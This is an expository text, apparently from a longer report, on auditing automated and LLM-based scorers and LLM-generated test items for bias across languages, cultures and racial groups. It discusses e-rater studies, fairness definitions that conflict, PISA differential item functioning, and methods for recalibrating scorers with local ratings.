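Suppose a scorer gives one group's responses an average of 3.1 and local raters give them an average of 3.3, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The standardised difference is (3.1 − 3.3) / 0.9, or −0.22. This is well outside the customary limit for a group in essay scoring, 0.10 in either direction, which Loukina and colleagues attribute to a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. It is also well outside the framework's limit for all test takers together, which Casabianca and colleagues give as 0.15.

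Even a difference of 0.2 points can change many decisions. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is 3, about 63% of the group would pass with human raters and 54% with the machine.

The sample size determines how far to trust the figure. Suppose the group has 150 responses, and the difference between machine and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard error of the average difference is 0.6 / √150, or 0.049 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 0.096 points, which is 0.11 standard deviations.

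The true difference therefore probably lies between −0.33 and −0.12, so the group only just fails the 0.10 limit. A sample this size could never show that a group passes, because even if the machine and human averages in the sample were identical, the true difference could be as large as 0.11. Cutting the margin of error to 0.05 would take about 680 responses per group, far more than most creativity studies have for each language.

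The limit of 0.10 is a convention for flagging when closer review is needed. It doesn't measure how many people would get the wrong decision, so the auditor should calculate that as well.

### How ETS looked for the causes of e-rater's errors

In 1999, Burstein and Chodorow found that e-rater gave Chinese speakers higher scores than human raters did, and gave Arabic and Spanish speakers lower ones. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, repeated the comparison with a much newer version. Machine and human averages were almost the same for most countries. But e-rater gave essays on a general issue from mainland China an average of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29.

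The difference was much smaller in Taiwan, so Bridgeman and colleagues concluded that it was cultural rather than linguistic. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China were teaching students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text. Human raters marked such text down when it was off topic, but e-rater could not detect it. The difference was also smaller on essays that criticised a given argument, where a memorised passage is harder to fit in.

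*Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2014) examined GRE essays from 2009 and 2010. These are some of its results for the general-issue essays.

| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
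| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

Essays from mainland China were longer than average and had more language errors, but e-rater gave them higher marks for organisation and vocabulary. Five expert raters then rescored about 400 essays on which human and machine scores had differed most. These included argument essays from Taiwan and by African Americans, which e-rater had scored lower than humans had. The review suggested that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content.

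The human scores may have contributed to the gap. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) explain in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* that raters seemed to apply rules and conditions, while e-rater added up weighted features. For example, a rater might give no more than a 3 to any essay that misses the question, however well it is written, whereas in a weighted sum good grammar can make up for missing the question.

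None of these differences changed anyone's GRE score by much, because ETS used e-rater only as a check. If e-rater disagreed with the first human rater, a second person read the essay, and the reported score came only from the human ratings. A creativity researcher who replaces the human panel with a scoring model has no human ratings to check it against.

### Why a scorer can pass one check and fail another

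When groups have different averages, an imperfect scorer cannot satisfy every definition of fairness. Suppose human raters give group A an average of 3.5 and group B an average of 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in each group. The scorer has no information about group membership, and its predictions correlate with the human scores at .80. Like other models that minimise squared error, it pulls its predictions towards the overall average of 3.

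| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Average machine score | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Average machine score when humans give a 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Average human score when the machine gives a 3 | 3.21 | 2.79 |

When human scores are equal, the machine score doesn't depend on the group. Yet machine scores are on average 0.18 points lower than human scores in group A and 0.18 points higher in group B. A machine score of 3 also corresponds to better responses in group A than in group B.

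Adding 0.18 to every score in group A and subtracting 0.18 from every score in group B would correct the averages and nearly close the gap in the last row, leaving 3.05 and 2.95. But then two responses that humans scored 3 would receive 3.18 and 2.82, depending only on who wrote them.

Loukina and colleagues found the same conflict in data from an English speaking test, which included 26,710 spoken answers from native speakers of six languages, each scored from 1 to 4. One of their simulated scorers used only the human score plus random noise, with no access to the speaker's native language. It still scored German speakers 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high, both beyond the 0.10 limit. Human scores averaged 3.35 for German speakers and 2.29 for Japanese speakers. In a subset where all six groups had the same spread of human scores, the differences fell below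 0.02.

They then tried three versions of a real speech scorer and measured how much of its error the speaker's native language explained.

| Version | Correlation with human scores | Error explained by language, overall | Error explained by language, at equal human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | .71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate model for each language | .72 | Not significant | 13.5% |
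| One model without the features that varied most by language | .67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Separate models removed the overall differences but more than doubled the differences between equally rated speakers. Dropping the features that varied most by language had the opposite effect and made the scorer slightly less accurate.

The last column needs some caution, because most answers had only one human rating, and two raters' scores for the same answer correlated at only .66. Suppose a German speaker and a Japanese speaker both get a 3. German speakers usually score higher, so the German speaker's 3 is more likely to come from a harsh rating and the Japanese speaker's from a generous one. A program that measured the quality of each answer perfectly would tend to score the German speaker higher, and the check would wrongly count this as bias.

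At equal human scores, such a program would appear to favour German speakers over Spanish speakers by about 0.18 points, and to put Japanese speakers 0.26 points behind them, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. The real scorer's figures were 0.16 and 0.33. The match could be partly luck, but much of the apparent bias may come from noise in the ratings. Casabianca and colleagues describe a statistic that estimates error against the average score many raters would give. It requires more than one rating for at least a sample of responses.

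According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Darlington proved in 1971 that leading definitions of fairness conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups don't differ on what it predicts. He also doubted that a compromise between these definitions would satisfy anyone, because psychometricians rarely agree on important definitions.

Which definition of fairness should come first usually depends on the decision the scores will be used for. For a comparison of country averages, the overall difference matters most. When individuals compete for the same places, equally good responses should get equal scores. Loukina and colleagues consider a scorer that fails this condition unacceptable in a high-stakes international test, even if it is equally accurate for every group.

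### LLM essay scorers by first language

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) reports the largest recent audit by first language. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open LLM from Google, on 480 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model then scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays, 1,100 from each of 11 language groups. ETS has published only a low, medium or high band for each of these essays, so Gayed compared the model's scores across language groups within each band.

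| First language | Share of essays in ETS's high band | Model's score relative to others in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The last column is in standard deviations. Gayed describes the pattern as higher scores for speakers of European languages and lower scores for speakers of East Asian languages. The amount of training data doesn't explain this pattern, since the model was trained on about as many essays by Korean speakers (56) as by Spanish speakers (52).

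Geography doesn't fit perfectly either, because Hindi is near the top and Italian is in the middle. The model's scores follow the groups' general level in English more closely. Across all 11 languages, the last column correlates at about .94 with the share of essays in the high band. One would expect this from an unbiased model, since the bands are broad and a group of strong writers will tend to be near the top of each. Gayed raises this possibility too, and says that telling it apart from bias would require ETS's exact scores or a second set of human ratings.

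The .94 does not rule out bias in the model, though. The model could be over-rewarding the same features that make German speakers' English good, such as familiar sentence structure. Gayed cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored German speakers' essays 0.29 standard deviations higher than human raters did. Pulling scores towards the average would have lowered the scores of such a strong group, so this result looks more like real leniency.

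Of the essays that ETS had scored in the high band, the model gave the same band to 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Whatever the cause of these errors, a university that used the model's scores and required a high band would turn away almost half the Japanese speakers who had met ETS's standard.

In another experiment, an LLM scored essays and also guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that first-language background affected scoring errors more than gender, which made a difference in only one set of essays. The gap between native and non-native writers was wider when the LLM had guessed correctly. This doesn't prove that recognising a non-native writer changes the score, because essays that reveal a writer's background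 probably have more unusual English, which may make them harder to score.

Some audits find little or no bias. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports none by language, gender or task in scoring French exams, on essays where the human raters agreed well. The result matters because it covers another language and a real certificate. As with the 150 responses above, however, the strength of such a finding depends on how many essays came from the smallest group.

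### LLM essay scorers by race and ethnicity

The evidence on race and ethnicity is mixed, partly because scorers err in different directions. The Hechinger Report describes an unpublished 2024 analysis in which Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by US students on a scale of 1 to 6, without showing it any examples. GPT-4o's scores were lower than human raters' by about 1.1 points for Asian American students and about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students.

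GPT-4o rarely gives top scores, which may explain some of the extra penalty. Humans gave a 6 to 732 essays, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to three. Asian American students had the highest human average, 4.3 compared with 3.7 overall, so this would affect them most. But if this were the whole explanation, the penalty should also vary among the other groups according to their human averages. Comparing essays with equal human scores would be a better test.

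In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on essays from the same collection. The model gave every group higher scores than human raters did.

| Group | Test essays | Agreement with human scores (kappa) | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 98 | .806 | +0.163 |
| Black | 366 | .808 | +0.148 |
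| Hispanic | 537 | .811 | +0.169 |
| White | 894 | .836 | +0.146 |
| Other | 106 | .808 | +0.178 |

All five groups exceed the 0.10 limit, but they are within about 0.03 of one another. The scorer's scores are too high overall, and subtracting a constant from them would bring every group within the limit. With 98 essays by Asian students, the margin of error for that group is probably about 0.12, so the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

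Badola and colleagues link the higher agreement for white students to their 47% share of the training essays. Their figures only weakly support this, because agreement was almost the same for Hispanic students, who wrote 28% of the training essays, and Asian students, who wrote 4%.

*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared eight LLMs' errors for Asian and non-Asian writers, and for older and younger ones. All except OLMo 2 showed relatively little bias, although error rates differed by up to 5% on commentaries and suggestions. "Non-Asian" is a broad group, so a model that scored Black writers too low and white writers too high could look fair in that comparison.

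### When the human ratings are biased

All these comparisons treat the human score as correct. Suppose a panel takes 0.3 points off everything written in a certain dialect, and a scorer learns to do the same. The scorer's average matches the panel's, its agreement with the panel is high, and it shows no error when responses with equal human scores are compared. DIF analysis doesn't detect the deduction either, because it is the same on every item.

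A scorer that ignored the dialect would be better, but it would do worse on these checks. It would score the group 0.3 points higher than the panel did, a standardised difference of +0.33 if the standard deviation is 0.9. An auditor who trusted the panel would report that the scorer unfairly favoured the dialect's speakers.

Thorndike raised this objection in 1971, complaining that earlier work had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure" to compare the test with (quoted in Hutchinson and Mitchell). Loukina and colleagues also acknowledge that human scores may be biased, but set the problem aside for simplicity.

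**Ratings from several panels** can reveal a bias that the panels don't share. The American and Chinese panels that rated images of food, fashion and architecture disagreed so much that a scorer that matched one panel's ratings would have failed an audit based on the other's. But the disagreement doesn't show which panel is biased, or whether either is. And if schools everywhere teach that a dialect is uneducated, every panel may mark down text written in it, even a panel of its speakers, and comparing the panels won't reveal that bias.

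Checking scores against **outside criteria** avoids relying on the raters. In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary checked whether the SAT, a US college admissions test, predicted Black and white students' college grades equally well. By her definition, a test is biased if its predictions are consistently too low or too high for one group. She found little evidence of bias at three colleges. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get, which would normally count as bias in their favour. But grades are also judgements, made by college teachers, and if those teachers mark Black students unfairly, the comparison still relies on biased judgements.

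Creativity research has weaker criteria. Creative achievements depend on money, free time and contacts as well as ideas, and groups differ in all of these. The questionnaires that Patterson and colleagues used had only small to moderate relationships with creativity scores, so they could reveal a large bias but probably not a deduction of 0.3 points.

**Controlled rewordings**, such as the same idea in standard English and in a dialect, can test a scorer without a known correct score for any response. If wording isn't supposed to count, the scorer should give both versions the same score. Having different members of the panel rate the two versions tests the raters in the same way. Comparing two versions of the same idea also reduces the number of examples needed. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, 150 pairs are enough to measure the average deduction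 to within about 0.05 points.

The weak point is the rewording, because an editor may make one version clearer or add a detail. Speakers of the dialect should therefore check both versions.

Rewordings are the most convincing reply to the objection when the suspected bias concerns language, but they can't show whether raters undervalue the ideas themselves. For example, a panel might find a use for a rope dull because the raters have never seen the festival it refers to. Rewriting the sentence won't help, and replacing the festival would change the idea. The best available test for that kind of bias is still a second panel that knows the festival.

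## Generating test items with an LLM and a scoring model

A scoring model can also help to write a test. An LLM drafts many items, LLMs answer them, and the system keeps the items whose answers the scoring model rates highest. If the scoring model underrates ideas from some culture, the system may discard items that invite such ideas before any person has seen those items. Fairness checks on the finished test won't reveal this, because they cover only the items that were kept.

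An early example is the creative psychometric item generator (CPIG), which Laverghetta and colleagues built in 2024 to write creative problem-solving items. Its LLMs, including Llama 2 and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old, but a 2026 generator still relies on simulated test takers and an automated scorer.

### Five rounds of writing and selection

CPIG starts from 50 word lists, which GPT-3.5 wrote in advance. Each list has three names, a place and an action, such as "Mark", "Amy", "Lucas", "beach" and "swimming". The lists give the LLM something definite to write about and make its scenarios more varied. Each round then has five steps:

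1. An LLM writes a scenario for each list. Its instructions include guidelines and a few example items, which in the first round are the work of experts.
2. A program discards faulty scenarios, and the LLM tries again, up to ten times per list.
3. An LLM writes 10 to 20 answers to each remaining scenario.
4. The RoBERTa scorer for this task predicts an originality rating for every answer. The average is the item's score.
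5. The program selects four items, which become the examples for the next round.

In step 2, the program drops scenarios that are too short, too hard to read according to a standard formula, or missing a fixed closing sentence. It also drops any containing phrases such as "on the one hand" or "must decide", because presenting two choices steers people towards them.

Step 3 requires varied answers, but LLMs tend to repeat themselves, so Laverghetta and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction. In the first, they simply asked the LLM for a creative solution. In the second, they gave it a demographic profile to play, such as a Hispanic woman who works in real estate. In the third, they replaced the profile with statements from questionnaires on traits linked to creativity, such as openness to experience.

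### Greedy selection and a limit on similarity

The simplest way to choose the four examples is to take the four items with the highest scores, a method called greedy selection. But those four may be nearly identical. If all four describe a difficult coworker, the next round will probably produce many more items about difficult coworkers.

Laverghetta and colleagues' alternative also limits how similar the items in a set are to each other. The similarity of a set of four items is the average cosine between the vectors of each pair. A new set qualifies if its originality is no more than a small tolerance below the previous round's and its similarity is no more than a small tolerance above. The program checks every possible set of four and picks the most original one that qualifies.

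Suppose the last four examples had an average originality of 3.2 and a similarity of .60, and the tolerances are 0.1 for originality and .02 for similarity. The new four must then have an average originality of at least 3.1 and a similarity of at most .62. If there is an item from each of the 50 lists, there are 230,300 sets of four to check.

Both methods produced more original answers and items that were less alike than choosing examples at random did. Greedy selection left far more near-duplicates in the final round than the other method. However, the limit on similarity is loose because it can rise each round. A set with a similarity of .62 allows .64 in the next round and .66 in the one after.

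### Rising scores without human test takers

Originality scores rose between the first and fifth rounds for every LLM that wrote items, and in some cases they more than doubled. But the same scorer was used to choose the examples and to measure the improvement. Repeatedly selecting for a high score will usually raise that score, whether or not the items would help people be more creative. The scorer is also much less accurate on problems that were not in its training data, and every CPIG item is a new problem.

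Length is another possible explanation, since the LLMs' answers were much longer than people's and often contained several solutions. Laverghetta and colleagues found that length and originality were weakly correlated for most of the LLMs (generally below .3), but they calculated this within the last round. Comparing answer lengths in the first and last rounds would better test whether longer answers caused the rise.

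Five experienced raters and two of the researchers also rated the items for complexity (how many demands a scenario contains) and difficulty (how far those demands conflict). A score of 3 out of 5 was ideal on both scales. The five raters did not know which round an item came from. More items had the ideal complexity in the fifth round than in the first, but difficulty hardly changed.

The raters' agreement was modest even for averages over several raters, with intraclass correlations of 0.52 for complexity and 0.49 for difficulty.

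The reviewers did not rate whether a scenario would make sense to people in another country. One published example suggests why that could matter. In the first round, a gardener named Noah has a customer who keeps asking for extra work. By the fifth round, a new family is stealing plants from the community garden and selling them at the farmers' market, and Noah's possible ally, his son's teacher, is a friend of the thieves. The later version gives people more to respond to, but it also relies on them knowing what a community garden is and who owns the plants in it.

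No human test takers answered any of the items. Laverghetta and colleagues warn against using them without much more review.

### Where cultural bias can enter

| Part of the system | Where it comes from | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | GPT-3.5 | Names, places and activities typical of English-language text |
| First examples | Experts in creativity testing | Their idea of an everyday problem |
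| Simulated test takers | Names from New York City and US census records | Everyone is a kind of American |
| Answers | In most runs, the LLM that wrote the items | Better answers to situations the LLM knows well |
| Originality scores | Ratings by people of Western background | Higher scores for ideas that those raters found original |

Laverghetta and colleagues name the last of these as a limitation and call for ratings from people with more diverse cultural views. They also acknowledge that biases in the LLMs may have influenced the items.

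For each demographic group of simulated test takers, the researchers took the three most common first names from New York City's 2016 record of baby names and the three most common surnames from US census data. The resulting test takers include Hispanic and Asian Americans, but no one who lives in Seoul or Lagos. An item about a problem with a landlord's extended family might get dull answers from all of these simulated Americans but excellent ones from people who have had that problem.

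Adding foreign profiles might not be enough. Laverghetta and colleagues cite research in which LLMs gave very similar answers to political and moral questions on which people differ widely. Even with profiles, the originality of the LLMs' answers varied less than that of people's. An LLM given a Nigerian profile may therefore write much the same answer as it would without one, or fall back on a stereotype.

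### How selection magnifies a small preference

A scorer that slightly favors one cultural setting can fill the examples with items from that setting, because only the highest-scoring items are chosen. Suppose a round produces 50 items, 25 in each of two settings, and the two groups are equally good. Item scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but the scorer adds 0.2 points to every item in one setting.

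The four examples are the top 8% of the 50 items. On average, about 12.5% of the favoured items and 3.5% of the others score high enough to be among them. The favoured setting's share is therefore 12.5 / (12.5 + 3.5), or about 78%, roughly three of the four examples. With a bonus of only 0.1 points, its share would still be about 65%.

Collecting more simulated answers would make this worse. Averaging over more answers removes random error, which brings the item scores closer together but leaves the bonus unchanged. If the standard deviation fell to 0.2, the favoured setting would take about 88% of the places.

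The four examples then influence the next 50 items. If the new items have the same mix of settings as the examples, the other setting soon disappears.

| Round | Favoured setting's share of all items | Its share of the selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 78% |
| 2 | 78% | 93% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

CPIG's word lists should slow this down, because they stay the same in every round. If the lists completely determined the setting, the items would remain evenly split, and the favoured setting would keep about 78% of the examples. If the lists and the examples had equal influence, that setting's share of the items would level off at about 70%.

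The similarity limit might help a little, but four scenarios set in an American office, beach, school and farmers' market could differ enough in wording to satisfy it.

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. No study has measured the effect in CPIG, and it isn't known whether its scorer prefers any cultural setting. As a simple first check, researchers could label the setting of each item in the first and fifth rounds, without knowing the round, and count how often each setting appears. They could then compare the counts with those from the runs that chose examples at random to find out whether the scorer was responsible.

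### Selecting within categories

A more direct remedy is to choose the best few items, say two, from each setting, so that a bonus for one setting can't exclude items from the other. *AlphaContext* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to keep a variety of styles. Its system writes long scenarios about the future, in which students have to spot possible problems. It places each scenario in a grid according to how personal or public its subject is, how much factual detail it contains and how many viewpoints it covers. A new scenario replaces an old one only if it belongs in the same cell and scores higher.

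The grid has no dimension for cultural setting, though there is no obvious reason it couldn't. The scenarios also have to pass a test with simulated participants, who may be talkative, normal or quiet. An automated scorer rates their answers for creativity, and scenarios with a low average go back for rewriting. A scorer with a cultural preference could still send back more scenarios from one setting than from another.

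Wang and colleagues, unlike CPIG's developers, tried their scenarios on people. Three psychologists scored the answers of 36 secondary-school students, and the students' total scores correlated at .377 with their scores on the alternate uses task. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .05 to .63. Students' idea counts matched more closely across the two tests than their novelty scores did, so the scenarios may partly measure how much a student writes. Wang and colleagues leave other languages and age groups to future work.

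### LLM-written items that people have taken

Luchini, Beaty and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of LLM-written creativity items, reported in *Automating creativity assessment in engineering design*. The items were design problems, such as how to reduce traffic in very large cities or bring clean water to remote areas. Forty engineers judged whether the items were clear and valid, 462 engineering students answered them, and 65 experts rated the answers.

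Fewer than half of the LLM-written items (43%) met the standard for content validity, but only 20% of the expert-written items did. The students' scores were highly reliable, with estimates of .92 to .95.

Luchini and colleagues matched their samples on race and ethnicity, so the engineers, students and raters are comparable. But reliability across all the students doesn't show that each item works equally well for every group. A student who grew up without running water may find the clean-water problem much easier than an equally creative student who didn't, or may dismiss ideas that the raters would have found original.

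A Polish trial did test for differences between groups, though only between boys and girls. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues mixed 96 items generated by OpenAI models with 96 official items from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. They gave them to 1,201 fourth-grade pupils in southern Poland in autumn 2024, with each pupil answering only some of the items. The IEA, which runs TIMSS, funded the research.

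Four items, two official and two LLM-written, showed differential item functioning (DIF) between boys and girls. The three that favoured boys were about electrical conductivity, and the one that favoured girls was about staying healthy.

On this evidence, the LLM's items were no less fair to boys or girls than the official ones. But only about 300 pupils answered each item, and the researchers had to use a strict significance threshold because they tested so many items, so they could easily have missed smaller differences. The trial also excluded pupils who were not native speakers, so it provides little evidence about cultural bias.

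The LLM's repetition may be a bigger concern. About 10% of the items it first generated were near-duplicates, and it repeatedly generated items on certain topics, including electrical conductivity. The researchers removed the duplicates before the trial. If another team left them in, a test might contain five conductivity items instead of one, and a modest advantage for boys on a single item would become an advantage on the whole test.

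The LLM's items differed from the official ones more clearly in quality than in fairness. In science, 32 of the LLM's 48 items had at least one statistical problem, compared with 19 of the 48 official items. Many of the LLM's science items were far too difficult. In mathematics, three of its items had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker pupils did better on them than stronger pupils.

### Asking for culturally responsive items

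A teacher who worries about cultural bias might ask the LLM to avoid it. In *STEM item generation*, Lambert and Jones asked ChatGPT-4o for 100 multiple-choice questions for an introductory biology exam, then for another 100 that were also culturally responsive. They made both requests from Lambert's own account, a new account, and an account with a history of far-right news and opinion.

In the second set from Lambert's account, ChatGPT typically put a nationality and an occupation in front of an ordinary question, as in "A Cambodian biologist preserves wild rice strains. Why is genetic diversity important?" The biologist's nationality is irrelevant to the question. Other questions came close to stereotypes, such as one that introduced genetics with cousin marriage in a Pakistani village.

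The request also changed what the exam covered.

| Account | Cells and genetics, ordinary request | Cells and genetics, cultural request | Ecology, ordinary request | Ecology, cultural request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert's own | 53% | 17% | 13% | 36% |
| Far-right history | 73% | 12% | 1% | 6% |
| New | 73% | 16% | 4% | 44% |

Animal structure and function, a topic that includes the human body, made up 55% of the culturally responsive questions from the account with the far-right history, compared with 11% and 19% of those from the other two accounts.

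A student who had studied genetics thoroughly would therefore do worse on the culturally responsive exam, for reasons unrelated to culture. A creativity test could have the same flaw if an LLM asked for cultural variety wrote mostly problems about farming and food.

Lambert and Jones conclude that a user's history influences both the topics and what ChatGPT treats as culture. The differences between accounts are large, but each account requested each set of 100 only once. Two identical requests from the same account might also have produced rather different exams, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the history. The shift away from cells and genetics is better established, because it occurred in all three accounts.

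Human reviewers can catch some cultural problems in generated test items, such as an irrelevant reference to a Cambodian biologist. *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (Stowe, Longwill and colleagues, 2024) looked for such problems in material generated for a large English proficiency test, including content that suits only some test takers. But reviewers don't know every culture well, so some problems will appear only when people from different groups answer the items.

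### Human-written items in PISA 2022

LLM-written items need to be compared with items written by people, which also work differently across cultures. Bokhove and colleagues analysed answers to the 2022 PISA creative thinking test from 137,851 students in 63 countries and economies. They grouped the countries and economies into ten cultural clusters and compared the other nine with the English-speaking cluster (Australia, Canada and New Zealand).

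Of the 30 analysable items, 25 showed DIF in at least one comparison. Most of the differences were limited, and 15 of them were flagged in only one or two clusters. The worst item was flagged in seven. In the cluster where its effect was largest, students typically scored about 0.4 points higher or lower, on a scale of 0 to 2, than equally creative students in the English-speaking countries. The OECD has not released that item, so outsiders can't examine it to look for a cause.

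| Cluster | Items with DIF | Items on which the cluster was at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa (Jamaica only) | 16 | 11 |
| Confucian Asia | 14 | 3 |
| Middle East | 14 | 7 |
| Latin America | 13 | 10 |
| Southern Asia | 13 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 8 | 6 |
| Germanic Europe | 8 | 8 |
| Latin Europe | 8 | 6 |
| Nordic Europe | 4 | 1 |

Students in Confucian Asia (here including Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong) did better than expected on most of their flagged items, and students in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands did worse than expected on all of theirs, but this is not an East–West pattern.

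Bokhove and colleagues offer possible explanations for two of the released items. One asks for three different titles for a comic about the climate. "Climate Change", "Rising Temperatures" and "Global Warming" don't earn full credit because they share a theme, but "Climate Change", "Cosmic Friends" and "A conversation in space" earn it. This item put Middle Eastern students at a particular disadvantage. The researchers suggest that schools teach these students to find the one most accurate title and to avoid playful ones in serious writing.

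In the other item, students see a large building with a spiral staircase and give three ways to make a library more accessible to wheelchair users. The scoring guide has many categories for building work and technology but fewer for human help. Three ideas about volunteers might therefore count as one, while a ramp, a lift and a delivery system count as three. This could disadvantage students who think first of neighbours helping one another.

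That is a plausible fault in the scoring guide, but the explanation goes well beyond the data. It draws on writing about African libraries and African values, but the only students in the "Sub-Saharan Africa" cluster were 906 Jamaicans. The researchers also examined the items and scoring guides, not students' answers. Counting how often Jamaican students suggested human help, and how often they lost credit for it, would test the idea directly.

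Bokhove and colleagues caution that differential item functioning (DIF) may indicate a lack of equivalence but does not by itself prove bias. Judging fairness also requires reviewing the content, translations and scoring.

PISA's developers had already drafted the tasks with translation in mind and tried them out in several countries, so finding DIF in many LLM-written creativity items would not show that LLMs are worse at writing them. The useful comparison is how often DIF occurs in each kind of item, and how large it is, when the same students answer both, as in the Polish trial.

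Such a trial in two countries can be fairly small if the aim is to find only the worst items. If scores run from 0 to 2 with a standard deviation of 0.7, then by a rough calculation about 50 students per country would usually be enough to detect a 0.4-point difference on one item. Detecting a 0.1-point difference would take nearly 800 per country, and testing many items at once would take more.

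## Correcting a scorer that does not transfer

A scoring model can fail on a new population by scoring responses consistently too high or too low, or by ranking them in the wrong order. The first error is easy to correct, but correcting the ranking takes new training data and sometimes a decision about whose ranking is right. A sample of local ratings usually shows what has gone wrong, if the local and original panels have also rated some of the same responses.

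| What the local sample shows | Probable fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High correlation, wrong average or spread | Level | Fit a line to the local ratings |
| Wrong average on one item only | Item | Fit a separate line for that item, or drop it |
| Low correlation, though both panels rank shared responses alike | The program misreads unfamiliar text | Retrain on local responses |
| Low correlation, and the panels rank shared responses differently | Different standards | Train a scorer for each group, or one model that keeps the groups apart |
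| Low correlation, and local raters disagree among themselves | Noisy ratings or several local standards | Collect more ratings before changing the scorer |

### Fitting a line to local ratings

The scorer in the pass-mark example gave 1.1, 1.7, 2.3, 2.9 and 3.5 to five responses that local raters scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Regressing the ratings on the scores shows that multiplying each score by 1.67 and subtracting 0.83 corrects the scorer. The table adds another scorer that gives the same five scores in the wrong order, so its correlation with the local ratings is only .30.

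| Response | Local rating | Wrong level: score | Wrong level: corrected | Wrong order: score | Wrong order: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| B | 2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| C | 3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| D | 4 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| E | 5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

With a pass mark of 3, the scorer with the wrong level passes C, D and E after correction, as local raters would. The scorer with the wrong order also passes three responses after correction, so its pass rate matches the local raters', but it passes A, the worst response, and fails D. Correcting scores with an upward-sloping line can't repair a ranking, because it never changes which of two responses scores higher.

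Real scorers fall between these two cases, so the choice of line matters. Suppose the correlation is .66, as it was for Ocsai on German responses, and the local ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Regression pulls the corrected scores towards the average, which shrinks their standard deviation to 0.59. With a pass mark of 3.5, about 13% of responses would pass on the local ratings but only about 5% on the corrected scores.

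The team could instead choose the line that gives the scores the same average and spread as the ratings. That restores the 13% pass rate, but the typical error for a single response rises from 0.68 to 0.74 points. Regression is better for estimating a single response's rating, and matching the spread is better for estimating pass rates and comparing distributions.

With a typical error of 0.68 points, 50 local ratings are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.19 points, and 200 to within about 0.09. The team should choose responses for local rating from the whole range of scores and hold some back to test the fitted line. It should also repeat the fairness checks after the correction, especially if it has fitted separate lines for different groups.

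### Retraining, or a separate scorer for each population

If the panels agree but the program scores the responses inaccurately, the team can add local responses and ratings to the training set. A large model may not need many. In tests by Ocsai's developers, a large model trained on 6,000 English responses instead of about 27,000 still had a correlation above .75 with human ratings, and GPT-3 reached .70 with only 20 rated examples in its prompt and no extra training. A new language or an unusual task could need more.

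If the panels disagree, training a scorer on their pooled data only produces a compromise between them. The simplest alternative is a separate scorer for each population. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, on choices between chatbot answers from the PRISM dataset.

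SCPO starts from a general reward model and compares its scores with local preferences. It can drop the pairs on which the two agree, which removes half to two-thirds of the data. It then gives less weight to the strongest disagreements. In the basic version, if the general model scores the locally preferred answer one point below the other, the pair counts for e^−1 (37%) of its normal weight, and if the gap is three points, it counts for 5%.

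| Starting model | Local choices predicted before training | After ordinary local training | After the best version of SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Tülu 3 | 62.6% | 62.9% | 63.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so these gains are small, and the stronger starting model hardly improved. Ordinary local training even made the OpenAssistant model slightly worse for South Africa.

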